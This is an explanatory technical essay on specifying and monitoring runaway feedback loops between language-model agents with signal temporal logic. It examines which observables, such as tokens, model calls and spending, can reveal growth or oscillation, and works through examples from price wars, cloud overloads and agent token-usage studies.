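# Choosing what to measure when specifying runaway loops between language-model agents

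## Agent loops and what a divergence specification says

A divergence specification is a formal condition, precise enough for a program to check, that is true when a process is growing out of control or oscillating. Engineers write such conditions for circuits, drones and aircraft, where the quantity to measure is usually clear, such as a voltage or an altitude. Software that runs on language models can also fall into feedback loops. Those loops carry text, which has no obvious magnitude, so someone must first choose a number to compute from it.

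A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web search or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which the agent issues tool calls and uses their outputs in its reasoning until the task is complete. The code around the model can be very short. For testing tools, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends a plain while-loop that alternates model calls and tool calls. Such a loop typically ends when the model stops writing tool calls or when it reaches a limit set in the surrounding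 code.

The model works only from its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, defines this as all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic explains that instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages and tool results all take up space in the window, and that each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 2,500 pages at that rate. A full window doesn't necessarily end a loop, since software can condense the older part of a long conversation and let the agent continue.

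In an agent loop, a model's output, or the result of an action it took, becomes input to the same model or another one. When agents work together, one agent's output enters another's context window as a message, so two agents that keep answering each other form a loop even if each would have stopped on its own. A runaway loop does not stop by itself and keeps consuming resources or causing effects with no further benefit to the task.

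Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, writes the loop as a rule on texts:

a(t+1) = F(a(t))

Here a(t) is the text after step t, and F stands for everything that happens to it in one step. In the simplest case, F wraps the text in a fixed instruction ("rewrite the following") and gives the result to a model. Tacheny also allows for loops that chain several model calls, such as one to draft, one to criticise and one to revise, and for loops whose calls branch and run in parallel, as in multi-agent systems. But models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same a(t) can lead to different successors. And an agent that edits a file changes what it will read later, so the rule holds only if a(t) includes the file.

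### A loop of prices

In spring 2011, a loop of this form ran on Amazon, with prices in place of texts. The biologist Michael Eisen followed it day by day in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), and the AI Incident Database has kept the full post. Eisen's lab wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

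Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival bordeebook, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and wanted enough margin to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in. Each rule makes sense for the seller who uses it, but together they took the higher price to $3,536,675.57 by the end of Eisen's second day of watching and to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

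One full round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so F(x) = 1.2684x. Any product above 1 makes the price grow exponentially. At this rate, the price doubles roughly every three days and, starting from $134.97, would take about 51 rounds to pass the peak. Anyone who knew both rules could have calculated this growth before either program ran.

A text loop has no multiplier to inspect. Tacheny points out that F has no closed formula when a language model computes it, and that nobody can verify the smoothness conditions that the classical stability theorems require. A criterion for a text loop therefore has to rely on observing the loop as it runs, and it needs a quantity to track, like the price on Amazon. An observable is any number that a program can compute from the record of a run, such as tokens per step, messages per minute, or the similarity of two successive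 messages. The observable chosen for the criterion is the state variable, although, unlike the price, it captures only a small part of the loop's actual state.

### The growth template

Suppose we have chosen a state variable, x. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing conditions on numbers that change over time. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026), in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification*, call it the standard specification language for cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls something physical. STL also works on numbers that don't come from a sensor. *Confidence over Time* (2026) applies it to a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning.

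An STL formula starts from comparisons between a signal and a constant. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. Growth is a comparison between a value now and a value earlier, which does not fit that mould, so the monitor computes a derived signal first:

r(t) = x(t) / x(t−d)

and the formula then constrains r:

G[0,T] ( r(t) > 1 + g )

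In these two lines, x(t) is the state variable at time t, and it must be positive. The delay d is how far back the comparison value lies, and r(t) is the factor by which x has grown over that delay. The number g is the tolerated growth per delay, so g = 0.25 allows 25 per cent. G means "always", and [0,T] is the window from now until T time units later. The formula is true when r stays above 1 + g throughout that window.

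The delay d needs to be chosen as carefully as the threshold, because it has to span at least one full round of the loop. On Amazon, d = 1 day gives a ratio of about 1.2684 every day. With d = 1 hour, the ratio would have been exactly 1 for most of the day, because the prices did not change between updates, and the formula would have been false throughout the rise to $23 million. This template does not cover a loop that repeats the same useless step at the same cost forever, because its ratio is 1 for any d.

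STL yields a robustness value, a signed number for how much a run satisfies or misses the formula. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) contrasts this with an older temporal logic, which would return only true or false. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) give the rules their monitoring software uses to calculate the value. A comparison f > c scores f − c, "not" flips the sign, and "or" takes the larger of two scores. It follows that "and" takes the smaller, "always" the smallest in the window, and "eventually" the largest. In their example, a controller's output must never exceed 1.1. One run satisfies the condition by 0.048, and another scores −0.198 because its output exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198.

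For example, if a state variable takes the values 100, 130, 170 and 220, with a delay of one step and g = 0.25, the ratios of successive values are 1.30, 1.308 and 1.294. These exceed the threshold of 1.25 by 0.050, 0.058 and 0.044, and the robustness value is the smallest of these margins, about 0.044. A positive value is bad here because the formula describes unwanted behaviour, unlike in the controller example, where the formula describes desired behaviour.

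Taking the minimum means that one slower step can disqualify a series that grows quickly overall. If x runs 100, 300, 900, 1,116, it grows elevenfold, but the last ratio is 1.24, so the robustness value is −0.01 and the formula is false. The much gentler series above still counts as divergence. A longer delay fixes this. Over three steps, 25 per cent growth per step compounds to a factor of 1.95. The gentler series grew by a factor of 2.2, which exceeds that threshold by about 0.25, while the faster one grew by a factor of 11.16, which exceeds it by about 9.2.

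### The oscillation template

Mandrioli and colleagues define an oscillation as the repetition of a pattern around an average value, damped if the amplitude falls over time and driven if it rises. For a numeric signal the plainest test uses a high level h and a low level l:

G[0,T] ( F[0,p] (x(t) ≥ h) and F[0,p] (x(t) ≤ l) )

F means "eventually" here and is unrelated to the F of the loop rule. At every moment of the window, x must both reach h and come down to l within the next p units of time. Such a signal keeps crossing between the two levels, and p is the longest gap allowed between two visits to the same level.

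Fixed levels guarantee a swing of at least h − l but do not show whether the swing is shrinking. Let x be 2, 9, 2.5, 8.5, 2.8, 8.2, with h = 8, l = 3 and p equal to two steps. Any three successive values include one above 8 and one below 3, so the formula is true throughout the record, with a robustness value of 0.2, even though the oscillation is dying out.

*On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek, 2012) describes the same problem with biological rhythms and traces it to the specification language, STL. An STL formula can describe a particular damped curve by listing its peaks and dips in order, but it cannot describe damping in general, with any number of peaks, because it cannot refer back to the value at an earlier peak. The paper's extension, STL*, adds a "freeze" operator that stores the signal's value at a chosen moment for comparison with later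 values.

The trick from the growth template works too, and stays within ordinary STL. Let A(t) be the difference between the highest and the lowest value of x during the last p units of time, and require in addition, once two such stretches are on record, that

A(t) ≥ A(t−p)

In the example, A falls from 7 to 6, so the extra condition fails and the series no longer counts as a sustained oscillation. Dluhoš and colleagues mention a similar fix, adding the signal's derivatives to the record, but warn that these can be hard or impossible to obtain. This is a minor concern for token or message counts, because computing A(t) takes only two log lookups. Noise is a bigger problem because one slightly weak swing breaks a strict inequality, so a practical version would allow some slack, perhaps 5 per cent. Ten successive losses of 5 per cent would still reduce A by about 40 per cent, so the formula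 should keep the fixed levels as a floor.

Mandrioli and colleagues prefer to look for oscillation in the frequency spectrum, where any periodic repetition appears as a sharp peak and nobody has to match up peaks and dips in the signal. In their comparison on drone and aircraft requirements, the frequency-based formulas captured the intended properties about as well as the ordinary ones and tolerated offsets and high-frequency noise much better. However, the method needs a long record, because the finest frequency difference a spectrum can resolve is one over the duration of the signal. Thirty steps of an agent loop therefore give a coarse picture.

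### Rates in a true-or-false logic

Much formal work on agents uses logics without numbers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over statements about those actions, each true or false at each step. This suits rules about order, such as "no refund without an earlier approval", but not conditions that require counting, such as "more than 20 calls in the last 60 steps". The operators can express that something held always, at some point, or ever since something else happened, but none of them adds anything up. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that Boolean past-time temporal logic cannot directly express a bounded error rate over a rolling window because it has no numeric aggregation.

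If the window has a fixed number of steps, a brute-force workaround is to list every pattern that breaks the rule. "At least 3 calls in 10 steps" requires listing 120 combinations, and "at least 20 calls in 60 steps" requires about 4 × 10¹⁵. Kekatos and colleagues instead recommend a logic with built-in aggregation or a stream language that computes with numbers, which they consider more natural.

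Xiao and colleagues keep the simple logic and do the counting outside it. Their monitor maintains counters, such as the number of calls to each tool and the tokens consumed so far, and the formula only compares these counters with fixed bounds. Each comparison is already true or false when the temporal operators apply. Comparing a running total with a constant is enough to specify a budget, but it does not express growth, so someone still has to supply a ratio like r(t) for that.

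### Score and alarm

A specification of this kind has two uses. In simulation, it provides a score for a search procedure, which varies the task or the agents' instructions and keeps the changes that raise the robustness value. This value is useful because it shows how close a run is to divergence. The formula is false for a run at −0.02 and for one at −0.60, but the first is far closer to diverging. In operation, the specification is an alarm that a monitor evaluates while the agents work. The same specification can serve both purposes. Xiao and colleagues compile each of their conditions once and run the same checker on live agents and on recorded runs. However, Dantas and colleagues found that existing runtime monitors for agents give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons, which is less than a divergence alarm would need.

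An alarm also comes late, because the growth formula refers to a window that lies ahead, and a monitor cannot confirm it until the window has passed. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite such formulas to look backwards ("during the last T, r always exceeded 1 + g"), which gives the same verdict T later. A monitor can reject the formula sooner, as soon as one ratio is at or below the threshold, and *mstlo* (2026), a paper on monitoring STL as data arrive, includes an "eager" mode that reports such early verdicts at once. Since confirmation takes the whole window, the window's length determines how much growth must happen before an alarm. With g = 0.25 and one ratio per round, an alarm after three rounds comes when x has nearly doubled, and an alarm after ten rounds comes when it has grown more than ninefold.

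Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, shorten the wait by predicting how a run will continue and bounding the probability that the full run will satisfy the formula. Their guarantee holds as long as the deployed system stays within a known statistical distance of the system that supplied the calibration data. They tested the method on a simulated drone swarm, and drone paths are much easier to predict than conversations.

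When several agents run on machines that each keep their own time, it is unclear whose clock should measure a window such as "within 5 seconds", a problem Koll and Abbas (2026) raise in *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock*. If every clock stays within ε of true time, a monitor cannot tell the order of two events whose timestamps differ by 2ε or less, so d and T should be many times longer than 2ε. Counting steps instead of seconds avoids this problem. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, "next" means the agent's next action, whenever that comes. But ten actions can take a few seconds or an hour, so a loop that repeats the same actions faster and faster looks steady.

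## What a measurement needs before it can carry a criterion

The full state of an agent loop is everything that can affect what happens next, including each agent's transcript, the files and databases the agents can read, jobs waiting to run, and the outside systems that the tools act on, such as a mailbox or a cloud account. Nobody records all of this, and an observable reduces it to one number. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) gives the classical definition of an observable as a measurable function on the state space. Many different states can have the same value. For example, a transcript containing a finished contract and one in which two agents repeatedly thank each other can both be 4,000 tokens long.

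Tacheny makes this distinction for embeddings, which are vectors that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The loop runs on texts, and the vectors are computed afterwards for measurement. Tacheny does not claim that they form the true state space.

### What a flat line leaves open

Growth in an observable, such as tokens per minute, shows that the loop is growing in that respect, but a flat observable doesn't rule out growth in quantities it doesn't measure.

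A measurement can stay bounded while the system it measures grows without limit, and control theory, the mathematics of feedback, has exact examples. *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Unknown Inputs*, by Zhang, Ayoub and Sundaram, constructs a system whose state consists of three numbers, of which an observer can read only the first. That number alternates between 0 and 2/11 forever. The second number starts at 1 and gains 1 every two steps, so after 1,000 steps it stands at 501. The inputs that drive the system never exceed 7/11 in size. The second number has no influence on the first, so watching the first for longer doesn't reveal the growth. If a hidden part of the state grows by itself, the output can even be exactly zero for all time, with no input, while the state grows without limit.

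For linear systems with known equations, engineers can rule out the worst case by checking that the system is detectable, which means that if the output stays at zero, the state must decay to zero. An agent loop has no such equations. Suppose two agents manage a company's cloud servers and exchange one short status message a minute, and each message leads to one tool call that starts another server. Messages, tokens and tool calls per minute are all constant, while the number of running servers rises by 60 an hour. Until the bill arrives, only a count of running servers, or of start calls minus stop calls, would reveal the growth.

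Zhang and colleagues also apply their result to alarms. An attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can try to build up as large an error as possible while keeping the monitored signal below it. Even without an attacker, a runaway loop can build up a large error without triggering the alarm if nobody chose the signal with that error in mind.

### Why the full state never repeats

In mathematics, a process is periodic if its state returns exactly, so that a(t+p) = a(t) for some period p. If the rule F is deterministic, one exact return proves that the process is periodic, because the same state always leads to the same successor and the cycle repeats forever.

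An agent loop that keeps its transcript cannot meet this definition, because the transcript grows every turn and no two states are equal. If two agents keep telling each other "after you", the transcript has ten messages after ten turns and twelve after twelve. Oscillation in such a loop can only be a property of an observable, such as the text of the latest message or the name of the latest tool. Under Tacheny's definition, which uses an observable, a loop oscillates if its embeddings alternate among a finite set of recurring clusters. Exact repeats are possible in loops that drop earlier text. In Tacheny's simplest loops, each text replaces the last one, and software that discards old messages can return a model's input to an earlier value.

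A repeated value of an observable does not determine the next value, because two states with the same latest message can have different futures. After the fortieth "after you", the model has forty of them in its context and may stop for that reason. An oscillation criterion therefore describes the part of the conversation already recorded, and it supports a prediction less firmly than a true repeat of the state would.

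### Order and range

Some numbers that a program can compute don't fit the templates for growth and oscillation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the comparisons that make sense on them. The growth template divides one value by another, the amplitude test for oscillation subtracts one value from another, and the fixed-level test only checks which of two values is larger, so each needs a different kind of scale.

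| Scale | Meaningful comparison | Example from a loop | Usable template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | topic code (1 = billing, 2 = refunds) | neither |
| Ordinal | more or less | a judge's rating of hostility from 1 to 7 | oscillation between fixed levels |
| Interval | equal differences | server temperature in °C | oscillation with an amplitude test |
| Ratio | multiples | tokens, calls, dollars | growth and oscillation |

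Percentage growth is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero point of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The hostility rating has the same problem. A rise from 4 to 5 is growth of 25 per cent, but if someone relabels the scale to run from 0 to 6, the same rise goes from 3 to 4 and counts as 33 per cent. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the loop would count as diverging under the new labels but not under the old ones.

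A state variable used to measure growth must also be able to keep growing for as long as the criterion requires. The share of tool calls that fail can never exceed 1. From a starting value of 0.1, it can rise by more than 25 per cent per step for at most ten steps in a row, so a formula that requires eleven such steps from that value is false for every possible run. Distances between Tacheny's embeddings are also bounded, because the vectors all lie on a sphere of radius 1.

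Context length is more misleading because it does grow at first. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling errors in agent workflows, describes how a conversation that outgrows the model's limit can silently lose its earliest content, including instructions and safety checks. From then on, the length stays near its cap and the growth ratio near 1, while the loop continues. An alarm on context growth would therefore stop just when the agents' behaviour may be getting worse. According to *SHIELDA*, agents in multi-agent discussions give repetitive or inconsistent answers once they have lost earlier instructions and viewpoints. A cap is harmless when measuring oscillation, provided that both levels lie below it.

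### Clock and scope

A rate needs a unit of time, and for agents this may be the second, the model call, the user's turn or the task. A rate that is steady in one unit can vary widely in another. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on converting text to tokens for agents, found that one user turn leads to 3 to 5 model calls at the median and 87 to 103 at the 99th percentile. Even if every call is the same size, tokens per turn can therefore differ by a factor of about 20 between turns.

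A second problem with turns and tasks is that they may never end. If an agent gets stuck inside a turn, "tokens per turn" receives no further values, and a monitor that evaluates it at the end of each turn never runs again. Average cost per completed task fails in the same way, because a runaway task never completes and so never enters the average. The measurement therefore needs a unit that keeps advancing while the loop runs. Minutes always do, and model calls do as long as the loop involves a model, but a tool that retries on its own can run for hours without a new model call.

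Scope is the set of agents, processes and time over which the program counts. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) states its scope clearly. In its system, an orchestrator hands parts of a question to sub-agents, and the token total for the question includes every sub-agent's tokens. Counting only the orchestrator's calls in such a system can miss growth among the sub-agents. If sub-agent calls double each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, the orchestrator may still send one batch of requests and read one short summary per round, so its own count stays at one call per round.

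Too wide a scope can also hide a loop. If a company runs 1,000 loops at 10 calls a minute each, the total is 10,000 calls a minute. If one loop speeds up eightfold, the total rises to 10,070, an increase of 0.7 per cent, which is far below the usual fluctuation. The period over which calls are counted matters too. If the counter resets to zero whenever a process restarts, the count for an agent that crashes and restarts every 50 calls will never exceed 50.

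### Load and harm

Traffic rises every morning when people start work, and a good state variable should make it possible to tell this rise from a runaway loop. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied overloads at cloud companies that persisted after their trigger had gone. They separate organic load, which comes from the system's clients and includes sudden spikes, from total load, which also includes work the system generates itself, for example through retries. In one of their illustrations, a database can handle 300 requests per second, and a cache in front of it answers 90 per cent of requests, so together they can serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database faces up to ten times its usual load, although the clients' requests have not changed.

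The same separation works for agents. Suppose a service receives 100 user requests a minute and needs four model calls for each, so it makes 400 calls a minute. A morning rush of 300 requests a minute raises this to 1,200, and so does a fault that makes each of the original 100 requests take 12 calls. Calls per minute are the same in both cases, but calls per request stay at 4 in the rush and rise to 12 in the fault. *TokTier* found a wide spread between turns, so this ratio needs to be averaged over many requests. The denominator must also count only requests from outside, because if it includes messages between agents, it grows with the numerator during a runaway and the ratio stays flat.

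A state variable also needs a link to some harm. Commas per minute have a meaningful order, no cap, and a clear clock and scope, but nobody would stop a loop because of them. Activity measures are more tempting but can be just as misleading. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, describes a server with a queue so long that clients give up before their answers arrive. The server keeps completing requests, so its throughput stays high, but its goodput, the throughput of useful work, is zero. Brooker also notes that more retries lower the everyday error rate but make it easier for a small outage to turn into a storm of retries, so the error rate can fall while the risk rises.

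The better alternative, which Brooker takes from earlier work on these failures, is a characteristic metric that reflects the state of the feedback loop itself. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) goes further and criticises the habit of starting from symptoms such as high latency and low goodput. It looks for the structural faults that make the failures possible, and outlines how to prove that a system with such a fault still avoids failure. This approach would be preferable for agents too, but the proof requires a description of how each component reacts, and no such description exists for a language model, so a monitor has to rely on symptoms.

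*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) names three harms of an unbounded agent loop, and each suggests a different variable: money or tokens for the cost of calls, the number of simultaneous calls for the use of a model service's capacity, and context length for pressure on the context window. One of its examples, from a real project, is a planner that keeps requesting a plan until the reply has the right format, and so never stops if the model never produces that format.

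*DeLoop* (2026) measures the link between repeated actions and harm. On CodeGym, a benchmark for agents, the small model Qwen3-8B took 10.5 more actions per task in looping runs than in loop-free ones, and the looping transcripts were 11,000 tokens longer. It failed in 85 per cent of looping runs and 68 per cent of loop-free runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 and 12 per cent, respectively. Difficult tasks may explain part of the difference, since they can cause both loops and failures. Still, the proposed mechanism is plausible: each repeated call uses up part of a fixed action budget and returns nothing new. The link can also be weak for a single run, since most of Qwen3-8B's loop-free runs failed too.

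### Totals, rates and growth rates

A program can compute three different state variables from the same count. The total is everything counted since the start, the rate is the increase in the total per unit of time, and the growth rate is the relative change in the rate. People easily confuse them because all three can be called "token usage".

The total rises in every running loop, healthy or not, so a rising total cannot serve as a criterion. Applying the growth template to the total does not fix this. A loop that makes exactly one call per step has totals of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with successive ratios of 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and 1.2. With a tolerated growth of 25 per cent, this steady loop counts as diverging for its first three ratios. Its rate is 1 call at every step, so the successive ratios of the rate are all 1, and the template correctly classes the loop as not diverging.

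The total is still useful for a budget, and it is the only one of the three that keeps rising when a loop repeats a useless step at a steady rate. The rate suits limits on capacity, such as the number of calls a service can handle per minute. Growth rates show whether a loop is diverging, but they are the noisiest of the three. If a steady loop makes between 90 and 110 calls a minute, the ratio of two successive minutes can be anything from 0.82 to 1.22. The noise is worse at low counts, where going from one call a minute to three triples the rate. A criterion on growth should therefore apply only when the rate is above a minimum, such as 50 calls a minute.

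### One loop, several curves

The choice of variable can change the verdict even in a simple loop. Suppose a user sends the opening message, two agents then take turns, and every message has 500 tokens. One of them makes a call every 30 seconds, and each call sends the whole conversation so far to the model.

Resending is the normal way to call a model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so the developer's program always sends the full history. Call number k therefore has an input of 500k tokens, and the total input after n calls is

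500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 250n(n+1)

*Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) derives this formula for a general message length. The table below gives its values for the two agents, along with the other variables.

| Variable | 50 calls | 100 calls | 200 calls | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message length (tokens) | 500 | 500 | 500 | constant |
| Calls per hour | 120 | 120 | 120 | constant |
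| Context (tokens) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | linear |
| Total input (tokens) | 637,500 | 2,525,000 | 10,050,000 | quadratic |

All four rows describe the same conversation. After 100 calls the agents have written only 50,000 tokens, so about 98 per cent of the tokens the models have processed are input. Someone who monitors message length or calls per hour will notice nothing unusual, even though doubling the number of calls quadruples the cost of input tokens. None of these figures is enough to tell whether the loop is a runaway, because the agents may be doing useful work at every turn.

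The growth template does not settle it either. With a delay of one call, the ratio for the context is n/(n−1), which exceeds 1.25 only up to the fourth call and falls to 1.01 by the hundredth. The ratio for the total input is (n+1)/(n−1), which exceeds 1.25 only up to the eighth call. A fixed percentage per step detects exponential growth, like that of the Amazon prices, but misses linear and quadratic growth once the loop has run for a while. A simple remedy is to divide the current value by the value at half the number of calls. This ratio is 1 for a constant, 2 for linear growth and close to 4 for quadratic growth, as shown in the last two number columns of the table.

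The curves also depend on the software around the model. If the program caps the input tokens per call, the total grows linearly. Dadhich calculates that, with 500-token messages, resending the full history uses about 6 times as many tokens as a 4,000-token cap after 100 turns, and 13 times as many after 200. A long document at the start hides the quadratic growth. In a six-call run that *TokenCast* (2026) analysed, each call had an input of about 130,000 tokens, which grew by roughly 500 per call. At that rate, the quadratic part of the total would need about 520 calls to match the tokens used to reread the document, so the total looks linear for a long time.

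Even "input tokens" needs a precise definition. Anthropic has a beta feature, message threads, that stores the conversation so that each later request sends only the new messages. In the example, the number of tokens sent per call would then be constant, although the model would still work from the whole conversation. OpenAI has a similar option but still bills all the earlier input tokens again. A monitor that counts only the tokens the program sends would therefore show linear growth while the bill grows quadratically.

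### If everything is bounded, nothing diverges

In the strict mathematical sense, a quantity diverges to infinity if it eventually exceeds every limit. No agent loop does this, because context windows have a maximum size, accounts have spending limits, disks fill up, and someone eventually turns off the machine. One can therefore object that a divergence specification describes something that never happens.

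The objection is correct about the word, but the specifications cover finite windows. The growth formula requires a ratio above 1 + g from now until T, so a run can satisfy it whatever happens afterwards. Tacheny likewise defines convergence and divergence over a finite number of steps, without any claim about the limit. A bound also doesn't prevent long overloads. Every system involved in the overloads that Huang and colleagues studied had a finite capacity, yet most of the overloads lasted for hours, and one lasted for three days.

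The finite window still leaves a difficulty, because useful work can also grow quickly. An orchestrator may split a task into 4 parts, then 16, then 64, and collect the results. Its call rate quadruples three times before it falls, and a formula with a short window would trigger an alarm. So T has to be longer than the longest burst of growth that the task can justify.

The system's limits then set a maximum for T. Suppose a loop spends $1 in its first round, its spending grows by just over 25 per cent per round, and the account has a limit of $1,000. The money runs out in round 25, so a formula that needs 30 rounds of growth could never be true in this system. A formula that needs ten ratios triggers an alarm after round 11, when the loop has spent about $43.

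## Tokens, model calls and spending

Tokens, model calls and money are the easiest things to count in an agent loop. A model provider reports the number of tokens with each response, the software around the model can log every call, and the provider sends a bill. All three fit the growth template, but they often lead to different conclusions about the same loop because each leaves out something that another includes.

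### What each count includes

A model call is one request to a model and its response. The input tokens are everything the model receives, and the output tokens are everything it generates. The output may include reasoning tokens, which the model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. Providers usually charge for reasoning at the output price but show the user only a summary of it, or nothing. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then replies "approved", a program that measures the messages between agents counts only the one or two tokens in the reply.

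Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider processed in an earlier call and stored for reuse at a lower price. Storing them is a cache write, and each reuse is a cache read. An agent loop normally resends the whole conversation with every call, so cache reads can make up nearly all of its traffic. *State of AI coding spend*, an analysis of 800 developers' use of coding agents, puts cache reads at 94.8 per cent of all tokens, cache writes at 4.2 per cent, other input at 0.8 per cent and output at 0.2 per cent. The agents reread about 406 tokens for each token they wrote. In that dataset, the "input" category covers only the uncached 0.8 per cent, so a monitor that relies on the label misses more than 99 per cent of the tokens the models read.

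*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by origin. Besides input, reasoning and output tokens, it lists communication tokens, which agents exchange with each other, and external tokens, which come from searches and other tools. These classes would help with diagnosis, since a rise only in communication tokens suggests a loop between agents. Bills don't separate them, however, so the software that runs the agents has to label each piece of text. It also needs a rule for messages that count more than once. A 500-token message to three agents adds 500 output tokens and 1,500 input tokens, and it adds input tokens again in every later call that includes it.

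The number of tool calls is a separate count, because a model can request several in one response or none, and some tools call a model themselves. Spending covers all of this:

spending = sum of (price × tokens) + tool charges + purchases

The sum covers every model and every kind of token, since each has its own price. Tool charges are per-use fees, such as the fee for a web search. Purchases are whatever the agent orders, and their cost has no fixed relation to the amount of text, since an agent can rent one server or a hundred with a 50-token tool call.

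### Same traffic, different bills

Suppose a provider charges $1 per million tokens for ordinary input, $1.25 for cache writes, $0.10 for cache reads and $5 for output. With the mix of tokens in *State of AI coding spend*, a million tokens would cost about 17 cents with caching and $1.01 without it, about six times as much. Providers keep cached text only for a limited time, so a loop can lose its discount if it slows down until each call comes after the cache has expired. If its token rate halves, its spending rate still roughly triples.

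Output tokens have the opposite problem, because they are expensive but rare. In the same example, they make up 0.2 per cent of the tokens and 6 per cent of the spending. If the agents write ten times as much, the token total rises by less than 2 per cent and spending by 54 per cent, before the extra text comes back as input. Tracking output tokens separately therefore makes it easier to notice when agents start to ramble.

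The price per token can also change while the work stays the same. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests and cost $1.3 million. Without the provider's "Fast Mode", the cost would have been about $300,000. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* gives the same range and also attributes it to execution speed. The same work would therefore cost $2.16 per million tokens with Fast Mode and about $0.50 without it.

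A single price rise has little effect on a growth criterion. The ratio jumps to 4.3 for one delay d and then returns to 1, so the formula is false if its window T is longer than d. A price cut is a bigger problem because it can hide real growth. If agents switch to a model at a quarter of the price while their token use quadruples, spending does not change.

Spending also depends on who pays for the tokens. Most of the developers in *State of AI coding spend* pay a flat $100 to $200 a month, while about half of all the developers use at least $1,000 worth of tokens at list prices. On a flat plan, a loop could use many times its usual number of tokens without raising the bill. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of model credits. Nobody noticed for weeks, and METR was not paying for the tokens, according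 to Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. This was theft, but a runaway loop on the same account would not have appeared in METR's expenses either. The simplest fix is to value tokens at list prices, whoever pays for them.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), cost data on Amazon's cloud service can also arrive up to 24 hours late, and the service's budget tool relies on this data. The log of actions, by contrast, records a model call or the start of a machine within minutes. In one of InfoQ's examples, a three-person agency whose bill was usually $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys.

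A constant lag in reported spending shifts the whole curve later without changing its growth ratio, but more money is spent before anyone sees that ratio. If the spending rate doubles every six hours, a 24-hour lag means the true rate is already 16 times the reported rate. A better state variable is an estimate the monitor computes from logged tokens and a price list. This estimate is available immediately, although it leaves out discounts and anything the agent buys outside the log.

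### Token curves from three endless workflows

Xing, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Your Token Is Gone*, measured token use round by round in three workflows whose agents never accepted a result. All three ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and an external limit ended each run after 50 rounds. For each round, they added up the input and output tokens of every agent.

In one workflow, a single agent kept rewriting its own work with the earlier versions still in its context. Another had a supervisor, two workers and an auditor. The last had three equal agents, which carried only the latest objection into the next round.

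| Workflow | Model calls | Total tokens | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50 | 1,333,546 | rising to 32,768, then flat |
| Supervisor, workers and auditor | 200 | 866,520 | 9,393 to 70,666 |
| Three equal agents | 150 | 304,447 | 5,023 to 7,251 |

The number of calls is a poor guide to the number of tokens here, because the single agent made the fewest calls and used the most tokens. Calls per round stayed at 1, 4 and 3 throughout, so their growth ratio would be 1 in every workflow.

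The single agent's tokens per round did grow. It used 6,976 tokens in its first five rounds combined, and from round 15 every call reached the model's context limit of 32,768 tokens. Round 5 alone cannot have used more than 6,976, so round 15 used at least 4.7 times as much as round 5. A criterion that requires tokens per round to double over ten rounds would therefore be met at round 15. From round 25 at the latest, both rounds being compared are at the limit, so the ratio is 1 throughout the second half of the run. If each call from round 15 on used exactly 32,768 tokens, those 36 rounds account for about 1.18 million tokens, or 88 per cent of the total. An alarm that turns off when the criterion is no longer met would have been off while the agent wasted most of its tokens.

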